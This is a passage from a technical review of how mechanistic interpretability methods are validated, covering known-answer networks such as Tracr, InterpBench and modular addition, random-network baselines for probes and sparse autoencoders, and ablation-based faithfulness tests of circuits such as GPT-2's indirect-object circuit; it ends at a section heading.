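Most language models have no concept layer, so researchers study them with post hoc methods, whose explanations are not guaranteed to be correct. Users of such a method need to know whether it detects mechanisms that exist and whether it also reports ones that don't. Medical tests need the same two checks, because a test that comes back positive for every patient catches every case of the disease but is useless for telling who has it.

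To check that a method finds real mechanisms, researchers need a network whose mechanism they already know. They can write the mechanism themselves, train a network to contain it, or analyse a small network until they are fairly sure of its algorithm. To check for false alarms, they measure a null baseline, the method's score where there is nothing to find, for example on a network with random weights.

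### Planted circuits

*Tracr* (2023) presents a compiler that turns short, human-readable programs into the weights of a transformer. One program computes, at each position in a text, the fraction of tokens so far that are the letter "x". The program determines what each component does, so a researcher can run a circuit-finding method on the compiled network and compare the circuit it finds with the known one.

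Compiled networks look very different from trained ones. Most of their weights and activations are zero, they have no superposition, and they use only a small part of the activation space. A method could find the circuit just by looking for nonzero weights, which wouldn't help in a trained network.

In *InterpBench*, Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) tried to make the test more realistic by training ordinary-looking transformers to contain a chosen circuit. They started from interchange intervention training, which assigns each variable in a program to a component of the network. During training, the researchers run the program and the network on one input, but replace a variable and the activations of its assigned component with their values from another input. They penalise the network if its output then differs from the program's.

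This procedure never tests the components that have no assigned variable, which may also affect the output. Suppose the program computes 3*x* + 2 and the assigned component computes 3*x*, but two other components add *x* and subtract *x*. The two extra terms cancel, so the network gives the right answer for every input and passes every test on the assigned component. But when *x* is 1, replacing the value of the component that adds *x* with its value from an input where *x* is 5 raises the output from 5 to 9. Gupta and colleagues therefore also intervene on the unassigned components during training and penalise the network if its output changes.

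Of the 86 networks in their collection, 85 implement compiled programs, and one implements a simplified version of a circuit that other researchers had found in GPT-2, an early language model. That circuit completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with the right name. The researchers tested five circuit-finding methods on 16 of the networks. ACDC, which removes connections one at a time and keeps those that matter to the output, clearly beat a version of subnetwork probing that selects whole components (*p* ≈ 0.0004). Earlier comparisons, which used circuits found by hand as the standard, were much less clear. A fast approximation called edge attribution patching did poorly, but a variant that uses integrated gradients did almost as well as ACDC.

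These networks are small, and each does only one task. They have too few features to show superposition, so Gupta and colleagues did not use them to test SAEs. The training also makes the test easier, and this is hard to avoid, because it teaches the network to respond cleanly to interventions, and circuit-finding methods work by intervening or by estimating what an intervention would do. Ordinary language models get no such training, and they may have backup components that take over when another one fails.

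### The modular-addition network

The modular-addition network is a more natural test case because nobody built its algorithm into it. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer to add two numbers from 0 to 112 and give the remainder after division by 113, so the answer for 100 and 20 is 7. After training on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs, the network answered nearly all the others correctly.

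They found that the network treats numbers as positions on a circle and adds them by adding angles. It does this at several speeds, or frequencies, at once. For frequency number *k*, the angle for one step is

$$w_k = \frac{2\pi k}{113}$$

The embedding, which turns each input number into a vector, represents *a* and *b* by the sines and cosines of *w*<sub>k</sub>*a* and *w*<sub>k</sub>*b*. The attention heads and the feed-forward block then combine them with the identities for a sum of angles:

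$$\cos(w_k(a+b)) = \cos(w_ka)\cos(w_kb) - \sin(w_ka)\sin(w_kb)$$

$$\sin(w_k(a+b)) = \sin(w_ka)\cos(w_kb) + \cos(w_ka)\sin(w_kb)$$

Finally, the output matrices compare this sum with every possible answer *c* and add up the results over the frequencies:

$$\text{score}(c) \approx \sum_k \alpha_k\cos(w_k(a+b-c))$$

where *α*<sub>k</sub> is the weight of each frequency. For the right answer, *a* + *b* − *c* is zero or 113, so every angle is a whole number of turns and every cosine is 1.

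One frequency would be enough in theory but would leave very little margin between right and wrong answers. At *k* = 14, an answer off by 8 gets a cosine of 0.998, compared with 1 for the right answer. The network mainly uses five frequencies (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52). With equal weights, their cosines would sum to 5 for the right answer and about 1.4 for the answer off by 8.

Nanda and colleagues tested this account in several ways. The matrix that converts the feed-forward activations into scores should consist of sines and cosines at the five frequencies, and removing these leaves less than 0.55% of the matrix's norm. The activations should contain the cosine and sine of *w*<sub>k</sub>(*a* + *b*), and the formula explains between 93% and 98% of the variance in the relevant directions and 95% of the variance in the final scores. Replacing the network's scores with the formula's reduced the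 loss from 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ to 4.7 × 10⁻⁸, so the part the formula left out had made the predictions slightly worse. Removing the five frequencies reduced performance to chance, while removing all the others slightly improved it.

### Checking the steps in sequence

Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues (2024), in *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations*, pointed out that these checks test the algorithm's steps one at a time. Small errors can build up across steps. If an explanation has ten steps and each is wrong on 5% of inputs, the whole explanation could be wrong on as many as half of them. They therefore proposed four conditions, which they call axioms, that each require a match on all but a small share ε of inputs.

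| | One step alone | All steps up to that point |
|---|---|---|
| The network's internal state matches the explanation's | Component equivalence | Prefix equivalence |
| The output stays the same when the explanation's values replace the network's | Component replaceability | Prefix replaceability |

Palumbo and colleagues say that Nanda and colleagues had given evidence resembling the two conditions on single steps but none for the two on sequences. They tested all four on the modular-addition network, using linear maps fitted to data to translate between its activations and the explanation's variables, and found no mismatches. They report ε as the upper end of a one-sided 95% confidence interval, which was 0.000335 in this test. Zero failures in about 8,900 trials would give the same bound, and that is roughly the number of pairs the network had not seen in training.

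The result depends on what counts as a match. The middle step produces continuous values, which will never agree exactly, so Palumbo and colleagues counted two states as equal if they had the same effect on everything that followed. When they rounded the values to one decimal place instead, ε for the internal state after that step rose to 1, the worst possible value. Rounding is a harsh test if all ten values (a sine and a cosine for each frequency) have to agree. Still, the explanation predicts what the network does with its intermediate values much better than it predicts the values themselves.

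Their other case study shows that the internal state is worth testing, because a test based only on outputs would have favoured the less accurate description of it. They trained a two-layer transformer to decide whether a logical formula with up to five variables can be made true, and it was right 99.76% of the time. They then wrote two explanations of the 34 neurons that mostly determine its answers. The simpler one misdescribed the neurons' state on up to 31% of formulas, compared with 18% for the more complex one. But when they substituted each explanation into the network, the simpler one changed at most 0.3% of the final answers and the complex one 1.3%.

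### Planted and natural mechanisms

The modular-addition result is among the strongest evidence for a mechanism, and other work partly extends it. Nanda and colleagues found broadly similar results for networks with other depths and other moduli. *Low Rank and Sparse Fourier Structure in Recurrent Networks* (2025) reports a version of the algorithm in a recurrent network and supports it by intervening on the weights. But the details vary even for this one task. According to *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025), one-layer transformers use a few frequencies, while one-layer networks without attention use about half as many as the modulus, which would be 56 here. The same paper cites evidence that changing the training settings can produce a qualitatively different mechanism.

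This network was easier to explain than a language model because it has so few possible inputs that a researcher can test every one. Its task also has an exact definition, and mathematicians already knew the identities it uses. Nobody has a comparable theory of how a model should summarise a contract, so an analyst would not know what to look for in the model's weights.

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, give an example of a success that did not carry over. They generated artificial 100-dimensional activations, each the sum of about 20 features from a list of 3,200 random directions. They then trained four kinds of sparse autoencoder on these activations and gave each the correct number of features and the correct number active at once. When all features were equally common, the TopK design recovered 99.9% of them. The other three reproduced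 about 67% of the variance in the activations but recovered almost none of the features, and one of them, BatchTopK, found 3 of the 3,200.

In a more realistic version, some features were thousands of times more common than others, and the least common could appear as rarely as once in 300,000 samples. TopK recovered 43% of the features. The other three designs recovered 7% to 9%, almost all of them common ones. All four reproduced 71% of the variance, so that measure could not show which SAE had found more features. Korznikov and colleagues then compared each design with partly random versions of itself on activations from a real language model, and TopK had no special advantage over the others. They concluded that its success had been an artefact of the simplified data.

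A known-answer test is more informative when a method fails it than when it passes, because a small, clean network is the easiest version of the problem. If a method can't find a mechanism there, there is little reason to trust it on a large network, where even a method that passed might fail.

### Random controls for saliency maps and probes

Adebayo and colleagues made random controls well known in interpretability with *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018). They took trained image classifiers and replaced the weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output backwards. A map of the pixels that matter to a classifier should change completely when the learned weights are gone. The maps from some methods did, but those from guided backpropagation, a popular method, hardly changed when the upper layers became random. They still showed the neat outline of the object that had made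 people find them convincing, much as a simple edge detector would.

In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019), Hewitt and Liang applied a similar control to probes, which are classifiers trained on a model's activations, but randomised the task instead of the network. If a probe detects a word's part of speech well, the activations may represent that property, or the probe may have learned the answers itself. In a control task, every word gets a random label that stays the same wherever the word occurs, so a probe can succeed only by memorising the labels. Hewitt and Liang defined selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task. On ELMo, a recurrent language model, first-layer probes were slightly better at detecting parts of speech than second-layer probes, but second-layer probes were much more selective.

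### Sparse autoencoders on random networks

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, applied this kind of control to SAEs. They used Pythia, a family of open language models, in sizes from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. For each size they trained SAEs on the normal model and on several altered versions:

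- the model as it was before any training
- a version with every weight replaced by random numbers of the same average and spread as the trained weights
- a version with the same replacement everywhere except in the matrices that convert tokens to vectors and vectors back to token scores
- the trained model with a fresh random vector for each token every time it occurs, so that the input carries no consistent information

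They scored 100 features from each SAE with a common automated procedure. One language model writes a description of a feature based on texts that activate it. A language model then uses the description to judge whether marked tokens in texts activate the feature.

In many settings, random networks scored close to trained ones, and only the scrambled input brought the scores down to about chance. This is probably because a random network still gives each word its own recognisable pattern. An SAE can find a feature that responds only to the word "contract", and a description of that feature will be correct even though the network has learned nothing about contracts.

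Heap and colleagues also found that they could distinguish trained from random networks by measuring whether each feature responds to one token or many. In trained models, features respond to a wider range of tokens in later layers, as expected if they represent more abstract things. In random networks, most features respond to only one token or a few, even in later layers. The paper says explicitly that SAEs may well capture more in trained models in ways the average score doesn't reflect. The scores also don't always overlap. Random networks scored lower than trained ones for the smaller Pythia models, and earlier work had found clear gaps for one-layer transformers and for models trained on chess games.

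### Random directions inside the autoencoder

Korznikov and colleagues left the language model intact and randomised parts of the SAE. An SAE has an encoder, which decides how active each feature is, and a decoder, which holds the direction each feature stands for. In one baseline they fixed the decoder's directions at random values, and in another they fixed the encoder's. In a third, "soft-frozen" baseline, the decoder's directions could move but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 to their random starting points. If the usual scores depend on learning meaningful directions, all three baselines should do much worse than a normal SAE.

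The table gives results for one SAE design on a middle layer of Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model, with standard deviations over three runs. Probing here means detecting a concept, such as a text's topic, from the single best feature. Causal editing means changing one fact about something, such as Paris, without changing other facts about it.

| SAE | Variance explained | Probing | Causal editing |
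|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 ± 0.026 | 0.720 ± 0.049 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 ± 0.035 | 0.728 ± 0.038 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 ± 0.014 | 0.554 ± 0.028 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 ± 0.013 | 0.641 ± 0.027 |

Automated descriptions scored 0.90 for the trained SAE and about 0.88 for the soft-frozen one. The paper concludes that its baselines match trained SAEs and that current metrics cannot establish that features are meaningful.

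The second conclusion is well supported, but "match" is too strong. The paper's headline figures compare the trained SAE with whichever baseline did best on each metric, and no single baseline does well on all of them. Across two models, three layers and two SAE designs, trained SAEs explained significantly more variance than the baselines in all 30 comparisons, and did significantly better in 21 of 30 on probing and 20 of 30 on causal editing. With only three runs per condition, a gap that isn't significant may still be real.

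The soft-frozen decoder is also less random than it sounds. A direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can also have a similarity of 0.6 to a different, learned direction. Two random directions in a space of 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.02, so the constraint leaves plenty of room for learning. This partial alignment is possible even though, as Korznikov and colleagues calculate, a random direction has practically no chance of starting within 0.8 of a given feature. Their results with a tighter limit of 0.95 are better evidence for their view, because causal editing fell only to 0.681. It fell to 0.554 when the directions could not move at all.

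Another problem with the causal-editing score is that an edit that does nothing scores about 0.5, because the score averages how often the target fact changes and how often the other facts stay the same. In the paper's results for Llama-3-8B, one frozen SAE explained none of the variance and probing was at chance, yet it scored 0.485 on causal editing. The trained SAE of the same design scored 0.527. On that model, the baselines come close to the trained SAE mainly because edits with either have little effect.

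Korznikov and colleagues say they are criticizing evaluation methods, not SAEs themselves. They advise anyone proposing a new SAE to train the three baselines on the same data, run them through the same tests over several seeds, and report the gap on each metric separately.

### Choosing the null model

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that the whole field needs such comparisons. The title refers to a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people and asked it to judge their emotions. The standard analysis found brain activity related to the task because it tested thousands of small regions without correcting for the fact that some would appear active by chance.

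The paper finds similar results in networks with random weights. In one experiment, it trains probes to tell positive from negative film reviews using BERT's activations. Probes on every layer of the trained model did much better than guessing. The paper then randomizes the weights 100 times and trains new probes each time. No layer of the trained model was statistically distinguishable from these random versions, although the later layers trended toward doing better. A random network can do well here because the average of its activations still records roughly which words a review contains, and a word like "awful" predicts a negative review whether or not the network has been trained.

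In two other experiments, training made a measurable difference. For parts of speech, the middle layers of BERT beat the random networks. For the latitude and longitude of places, the experiment compared Pythia-160M with versions in which everything except the token embeddings was randomised. The embeddings alone explained about 45% of the variance in location. Random layers reduced this to about 38%, whereas the trained layers raised it slightly, and by the end the trained model was far above the random ones.

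Heap and colleagues acknowledge that a random network still performs a simple computation, such as preserving the structure of its input, and that an SAE may describe this computation faithfully. In that case, a high score on a random network is valid, and a problem arises only when someone presents the same score on a trained model as evidence that the model learned something.

The right comparison therefore depends on the claim. Fully random weights test whether training contributed anything. Random layers with trained embeddings test whether the layers added anything to the embeddings, and shuffled labels test whether a probe could have found a pattern by luck. The size of the random weights also matters, since in Heap and colleagues' experiments, random networks with weights rescaled to match the trained model resembled it more than the untrained model did. For some claims about circuits,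 a random network isn't a useful comparison because it can't do the task and so has no behaviour for a circuit to explain. Researchers have instead tried pruning a circuit for a nonsense task.

### A score of 0.80 against 0.74

Suppose a method generates descriptions of 100 features, and a judge uses them to predict which texts activate each feature. Guessing would score 0.50. The descriptions score 0.80 on average for a trained model and 0.74 for a copy with random weights.

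The random copy gets 0.24 of the 0.30 points above guessing without any training, so a score of 0.80 is not strong evidence by itself that the method has found what the model learned. This doesn't mean that 80% of the features are artefacts, because the features in the two networks may not be the same. The relevant evidence is the difference of 0.06 between the two scores, which needs a measure of uncertainty.

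The choice of features is one source of uncertainty. If scores vary from feature to feature with a standard deviation of 0.15, the average of 100 features has a standard error of 0.015. The difference between two such averages has a standard error of about 0.021, so its 95% interval runs from 0.02 to 0.10. This interval applies only to these two networks, and another random network might have scored 0.79.

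The researcher should therefore repeat the entire procedure on many random networks. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives a simple test for the result:

$$p = \frac{1 + \text{number of random networks that score at least } 0.80}{1 + \text{number of random networks}}$$

If none of 20 random networks reaches 0.80, *p* is 1/21, or about 0.048. If one does, *p* is 2/21, or about 0.095. With only one random network, *p* can't be lower than 1/2, so the original comparison could not have been significant by this test.

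The trained side varies too, because an SAE trained again from a different random start will find somewhat different features. Suppose five SAEs on the trained model average 0.80 and 20 on random networks average 0.74, with a standard deviation of 0.02 in each group. The standard error of the difference is then

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.02^2}{5} + \frac{0.02^2}{20}} = 0.01$$

and a 95% interval that allows for the small samples runs from about 0.04 to 0.08. That would support the claim that, on this metric, SAEs on this model score higher than SAEs on random networks of the same design. To extend the claim to other models trained in the same way, the researcher would have to train some.

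Whether 0.06 is a large gap depends on how noisy the metric is. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) compared published scores for one SAE with scores from its own repeated runs. On a metric that tests how well an SAE helps remove a misleading correlation, the two differed by 0.042, well within the standard deviation between runs. For automated descriptions of 1,000 random features, the spread was only about 0.004. A gap of 0.06 could easily be noise on the first metric but would be far larger than the spread on the second.

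Even a solid difference doesn't show which part of the model it comes from. If random layers with trained embeddings score 0.79, nearly all of the improvement comes from the embeddings, and the researcher has little evidence about the layers. The average also doesn't show how the improvement is distributed across features. Every feature might be slightly better than in a random network, or a quarter of them might score 0.98 while the rest stay at 0.74. Someone who wants to use particular features needs to know which of these is the case, and can find out by comparing each feature's score with the range of scores in random networks.

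A feature that passes this comparison may still have a misleading label. The "sports" unit that also encoded gender would easily outscore the random networks, because its label predicts very well which texts activate it.

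## Measuring faithfulness by intervention

To test whether a model uses a proposed circuit in the way they describe, researchers change the model's activations while it runs and check whether the output responds as their explanation implies. Comparing a trained network with random ones can show that a method has found something that came from training, but it can't show that the model uses the circuit as described.

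### Switching off everything else

The usual test of a circuit has four steps.

1. Choose a behaviour, a set of prompts that bring it out, and a score. The score is often the logit difference, which is the model's raw score for the right answer minus its raw score for a particular wrong one.
2. Propose a circuit, by hand or with a search algorithm.
3. Ablate everything outside the circuit and run the model on the prompts.
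4. Compare the score with that of the intact model.

If a circuit accounts for a model's performance on a task, ablating the rest of the model should barely change the score. But "ablate" can mean several things, and *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) describes what each kind of ablation removes.

Zero ablation replaces an activation with zeros, which are meant to represent "no contribution". But zero is an arbitrary value, and later components may rely on the activation's usual average as a fixed offset.

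Mean ablation replaces a component's activation with its average over a reference set of prompts. This removes what varies across the set and keeps what is constant, so using it means assuming that the constant part doesn't belong to the behaviour under study. The average may also be a value the component never produces. For example, if a head outputs 4 on half the prompts and −4 on the rest, its average is 0.

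Resample ablation replaces an activation with the one from a run on another prompt, so it is activation patching used to remove information. The model does produce each inserted value on some prompt, although the combination of values may be new. The method assumes that the two prompts differ only in what the researcher wants to remove. The inserted activation also adds information, which may favour a different answer.

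Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, put the result on a scale with two fixed points:

$$f = \frac{m(\text{circuit}) - m(\text{fully ablated model})}{m(\text{full model}) - m(\text{fully ablated model})}$$

Here *m* is the score. A value of 0 means the circuit does no better than a model with every component ablated, and 1 means it scores the same as the full model.

The type of ablation can reverse the conclusion about whether a proposed circuit is faithful. Suppose a model has to choose between "Mary" and "John". Head A outputs 4 when the correct answer is Mary and −4 when it is John. Head B outputs 1 on every prompt, indicating that the next word is a name. A later layer multiplies the two outputs, and the product is the model's preference for Mary. A researcher proposes that head A alone is the circuit and tests it on a prompt whose answer is Mary, where the full model scores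 4 × 1 = 4. The reference prompts are split evenly between the two answers, and the resampled activations come from a prompt whose answer is John.

| Ablation | Circuit | Fully ablated model | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 4 × 0 = 0 | 0 × 0 = 0 | (0 − 0) / (4 − 0) = 0 |
| Mean | 4 × 1 = 4 | 0 × 1 = 0 | (4 − 0) / (4 − 0) = 1 |
| Resample | 4 × 1 = 4 | −4 × 1 = −4 | (4 + 4) / (4 + 4) = 1 |

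Both conclusions are correct, but they concern different tasks. Head A is enough to choose between the names once something else has established that a name comes next. Under zero ablation, Head A would have to do both, and it isn't enough for that.

Faithfulness can also exceed 1. If we add a head C that works against the right answer, contributing −1 when the prompt calls for Mary and +1 when it calls for John, the full model now scores 3. Under mean ablation, C's contribution becomes 0, so head A alone scores 4 and its faithfulness is 4/3, or about 1.33. The circuit outperforms the model because it leaves out a head that lowers the model's score. A circuit can also have a faithfulness of exactly 1 while leaving out heads that affect the score, because omitting one head that adds a point and another that subtracts one leaves the total unchanged.

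### The indirect-object circuit

The circuit that Gupta and colleagues simplified for their collection of test networks comes from *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022). The paper studied how GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers of 12 attention heads, predicts the last word of sentences in which Mary and John go somewhere together and John then gives a drink to somebody. The right answer is the indirect object, Mary. Over 100,000 such prompts, the logit of the right name exceeded that of the wrong name by 3.56 on average, a difference that makes the right name about 35 times as likely as the wrong one. The model gave the right name the higher probability 99.3% of the time.

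Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the model's output. They replaced a head's output with its value on a sentence containing three unrelated names, but only along chosen paths to later parts of the model, and looked for large drops in the logit difference. The resulting circuit has 26 heads in seven classes and includes 1.1% of all pairs of a head and a position in the text.

Three classes carry out the main steps. At the second "John", duplicate-token heads attend to the first "John" and record that the name has already occurred. S-inhibition heads (S stands for the subject, John) carry this signal to the end of the sentence, where it makes the name-mover heads attend less to John. The name movers then attend to Mary and copy her name to the output. Two more classes, induction heads and previous-token heads, detect the repetition by another route. Negative name movers lower the score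 of the correct name, as head C does in the example. The seventh class consists of backups.

To test directly whether name movers copy names, the researchers gave each one individual names and checked whether the same name appeared among the five tokens whose scores the head's output raised most. It did so in over 95% of cases for all three name movers, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

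To test faithfulness, Wang and colleagues used mean ablation, replacing the output of each attention head outside the circuit with its average over sentences of the same form but with three unrelated names. These averages keep the grammar and the fact that a name comes next, but not which name is repeated. The circuit's logit difference was 0.46 below the full model's, so it retained 87% of the score. However, they left all the feed-forward blocks running, and the model can't do the task when every block after the first layer is removed. The 87% is therefore the score of the 26 heads together with every feed-forward block in the model.

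### Completeness and minimality

A faithful circuit can still leave out much of what the model uses. Wang and colleagues give the example of a model with two identical sub-circuits, either of which is enough to produce the answer. One alone would be perfectly faithful, but an account that mentioned only that one would miss half the mechanism. They therefore also required completeness. For every set of components *K* in the circuit *C*, removing *K* should affect the circuit and the model *M* about equally, so that this gap stays small:

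$$|F(C \setminus K) - F(M \setminus K)|$$

where *F* is the average logit difference. In the example, removing the known sub-circuit leaves the circuit with nothing, while the model still answers correctly.

GPT-2 has this kind of redundancy. When the researchers disabled all three name movers, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because other heads took over the copying. The researchers added eight of these heads to the circuit as backup name movers. They suspected that the redundancy comes from dropout, a training technique that randomly disables parts of a network, but did not test this.

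Wang and colleagues could not check every *K*, since 26 heads have about 67 million subsets. They first tried random sets and whole classes of heads, and the gaps were small. Then they built sets one component at a time, each time adding the component that widened the gap most. They found gaps of up to 3.09, or 87% of the model's original score. These sets mixed heads from several classes and had no obvious meaning. The circuit is therefore incomplete by their own criterion, but the tests on random sets and whole classes had not revealed this.

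A simpler circuit that omitted the backup and negative heads shows why the additional test is useful. Its logit difference was within 0.1 of the model's, so on faithfulness alone it looked at least as good as the full circuit. Removing random sets or whole classes of heads showed that it was incomplete. However, the deliberate search found similarly large gaps in both circuits.

Minimality requires every component in the circuit to matter. For each one, there must be some set *K* of other components such that removing the component after *K* has been removed noticeably changes the score. Every component of the indirect-object circuit passed, but some changed the logit difference by only about 1% of its original value, and the researchers could choose a favourable *K* for each. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (2024) replaces such judgements with formal statistical tests.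 A published circuit for completing the documentation of Python functions passed the paper's minimality test. Removing 20% of the connections from two of the circuits it examined made little difference to how well they approximated the model.

Wang and colleagues also predicted that if the model finds the answer by looking for the repeated name, repeating the other name too should confuse it. When they inserted a sentence such as "Mary had a good day", the model preferred the wrong name in 23.4% of cases, up from 0.7%. With an extra sentence about John instead, the rate was 0.4%, so the added length was not the cause. The researchers admit that someone could have thought of this trick without knowing the circuit. Still, the prediction could have failed, and it held on prompts they had not used to construct the explanation.

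### Causal scrubbing

Ablating everything outside a circuit tests which parts matter, but not what they do. *Rigorously Testing Interpretability Hypotheses Using Causal Scrubbing* (Chan, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues, 2022) proposed an algorithm that tests both. A hypothesis about what a component represents implies that some of its activations are interchangeable. If a component represents only whether a number is even, its activation for 4 should work just as well when the input is 10.

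The algorithm turns this idea into a procedure:

1. Write the hypothesis as a diagram of steps, assign each step to a part of the model, and state what information that part carries.
2. Take an input and work back from the output. For each part in the diagram, pick at random another input for which the part should carry the same information, and insert its activation from that input.
3. For everything that the hypothesis treats as irrelevant, insert activations from inputs picked without any such restriction.
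4. Repeat this over many inputs and measure how much of the model's performance survives.

*Causal Scrubbing*, Redwood Research's own presentation of the same work, applies the method to a model that decides whether a sequence of parentheses is balanced. Suppose the hypothesis is that one component checks whether there are as many closing as opening parentheses, and another checks that no parenthesis closes before it has opened. For the balanced input "()", the first component could receive its activation from ")(", which has equal numbers. The second could receive its activation from "(((", where nothing closes too early. Neither sequence is balanced, but if the hypothesis is right, the model should still answer "balanced".

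This test is arguably too strict, because it randomises every piece of information that the hypothesis omits, including pieces that matter only slightly. As with the many-step explanations that Palumbo and colleagues discussed, small losses build up, so the score can be low even if the account of each part is almost right. The algorithm also requires a claim about every part, but researchers often know only which paths matter. Miller and colleagues note that a later method dropped this requirement for testing which paths matter. They add that full scrubbing is often impractical, because it treats each path through the model separately and the number of paths grows exponentially with the number of layers.

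The criticism is strongest when someone reads a low score as proof that the central idea is wrong. A low score shows that the model uses information missing from the hypothesis, which may be a detail or the main mechanism. But the test is lenient toward vague hypotheses. For example, a diagram with the single step "the whole model computes its output" passes under every permitted replacement and explains nothing. A scrubbing score is therefore informative only when read together with the hypothesis being tested.

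### How far the score depends on the method

Miller and colleagues identified six choices that researchers make in any circuit test, including whether to ablate components or the connections between them, which values to insert, and at which positions in the text to insert them. They compared seven earlier papers and found that no two had made the same choices.

They then retested the indirect-object circuit, which Wang and colleagues had described in terms of connections but tested by ablating whole heads. When they ablated connections instead, at the positions the circuit specifies, the median score rose well above 100%, even though this version of the test matches the original hypothesis best. Resample ablation gave lower scores than mean ablation, significantly so for whole heads, and ablating at every position also lowered the scores.

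The order of the arithmetic also affected the result. Wang and colleagues averaged the logit differences across prompts, then divided the circuit's average by the model's. Dividing for each prompt first and then averaging the percentages gave much higher values. For example, if the model's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 0.5, and the circuit's are 3 and 1.5, the averages are equal and the first method gives 100%. The second method gives 75% and 300%, which average 188%.

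Scores also varied widely between prompts, with some outliers in the tens of thousands of percent. A circuit can match the model on average while overshooting on some prompts and failing on others, so Miller and colleagues recommend reporting the worst case as well as the average.

These results need not mean that the circuit is wrong. Some of the choices have a right answer, since a researcher who describes a circuit as a set of connections should test the connections. But Miller and colleagues argue that the type of ablation is part of the definition of the task, as it was with heads A and B. Their clearest evidence comes from a network that Tracr compiled to compute the share of tokens that are "x". One of its connections matters only because it carries each token's position. Zero ablation destroys that information, so the connection belongs in the circuit. Resample ablation inserts activations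 from another text, where the positions are the same, so the connection can be left out.

Even when a circuit is planted in a model, the correct answer depends on the type of ablation. An earlier study used the zero-ablation circuit as the correct answer but tested search algorithms that use or approximate resample ablation, and none fully recovered the circuit. Miller and colleagues adapted two of the three algorithms to work on connections and used the resample-ablation circuit as the correct answer instead. All three algorithms then recovered it perfectly.

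Resample ablation can also push a score below chance. When Pythia-2.8B had to choose an athlete's sport from three options, mean ablation of the whole model left about 33% of answers correct, the same as guessing. Resample ablation left 0%, because the inserted activations always came from an athlete in a different sport. The published circuit also scored 0% under resample ablation. This doesn't contradict the researchers who found it, because they were looking for where the model recalls the fact, not for the complete circuit. But a reader who saw only the 0% might conclude that the circuit contributes nothing.

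### Patching a single direction

Whole heads and blocks are coarse units, and researchers often want to know which direction in a component's activations carries a piece of information. They can patch the direction alone. If **v** is a direction of length 1, patching from prompt A into prompt B changes B's activation to

$$\text{act}_B + (p_A - p_B)\,\mathbf{v}$$

where *p*<sub>A</sub> and *p*<sub>B</sub> are the amounts of **v** in the two activations. If the output changes as it would if B had A's value of some feature, it is tempting to conclude that the model stores the feature along **v**.

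Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed that this conclusion can be wrong. Their smallest example is a network that returns its input *x*. It has three hidden units with values (*x*, 0, *x*), and its output is

$$y = 0\cdot h_1 + 2\cdot h_2 + 1\cdot h_3$$

The third unit carries the signal. The first varies with the input but doesn't affect the output, so it is disconnected. The second would affect the output but is always zero, so it is dormant.

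Patching along the direction halfway between the first two units, from an input of 5 into an input of 1, changes the hidden values from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1). The first unit supplies the difference between the inputs, and the patch spreads it over both units. The output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, the same as if the patch had replaced the signal in the third unit. But the third unit still holds 1, and the output changed through the second unit, which plays no part when the network runs normally.

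Makelov and colleagues found the same pattern in GPT-2 small. One signal in the indirect-object circuit records whether the repeated name came first or second. They searched for a direction carrying this signal in the feed-forward block of layer 8, where Wang and colleagues had found no significant contribution. They used distributed alignment search (DAS), which adjusts a direction until patching it has the desired effect on the output. The table shows how much patches reduced the model's preference for the right name. A reduction of 100% leaves no preference, and a negative figure means the preference grew.

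| What they patched | Reduction in preference | Answers flipped |
|---|---|---|
| The whole feed-forward block | −8% | 0.0% |
| The direction that DAS found in the block | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| The direction that DAS found in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |

Patching one direction in the block had a large effect, but patching the entire block, including that direction, had almost none. The whole-block patch inserts a combination of values that occurs in a real run, while the one-direction patch creates one that doesn't. Removing the direction's disconnected part, which can't influence the output by itself, eliminated most of the one-direction patch's effect. Such parts are easy to find because the block has 3,072 hidden activations but only 768 outputs, so at least three quarters of the hidden dimensions have no effect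 on the output. For the direction in the residual stream, removing the disconnected part only reduced the effect from 140.7% to 127.5%.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues, who include the developers of DAS, objected in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (2024) that intuitive and desirable explanations can also count as illusions under this definition. They attributed the cases in real models to how Makelov and colleagues had trained and evaluated their directions.

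The original paper partly supports the first objection. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that the labels in the three-unit network depend on the choice of coordinates, since rotating the hidden layer turns the "illusory" direction into the one that carries the signal. In GPT-2, though, a similar rotation would have to mix the feed-forward block with the residual stream, which are separate parts of the architecture. One could also describe the block as containing two signals that normally cancel, but Makelov and colleagues think it implausible that nearly every such block would have a perfectly balanced pair. Under either description, the results for the block show that a successful patch along one direction is weak evidence that the model normally uses it. Patching the whole component and repeating the patch without the disconnected part are useful checks that take little extra compute.

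### Moving a head's state to another prompt

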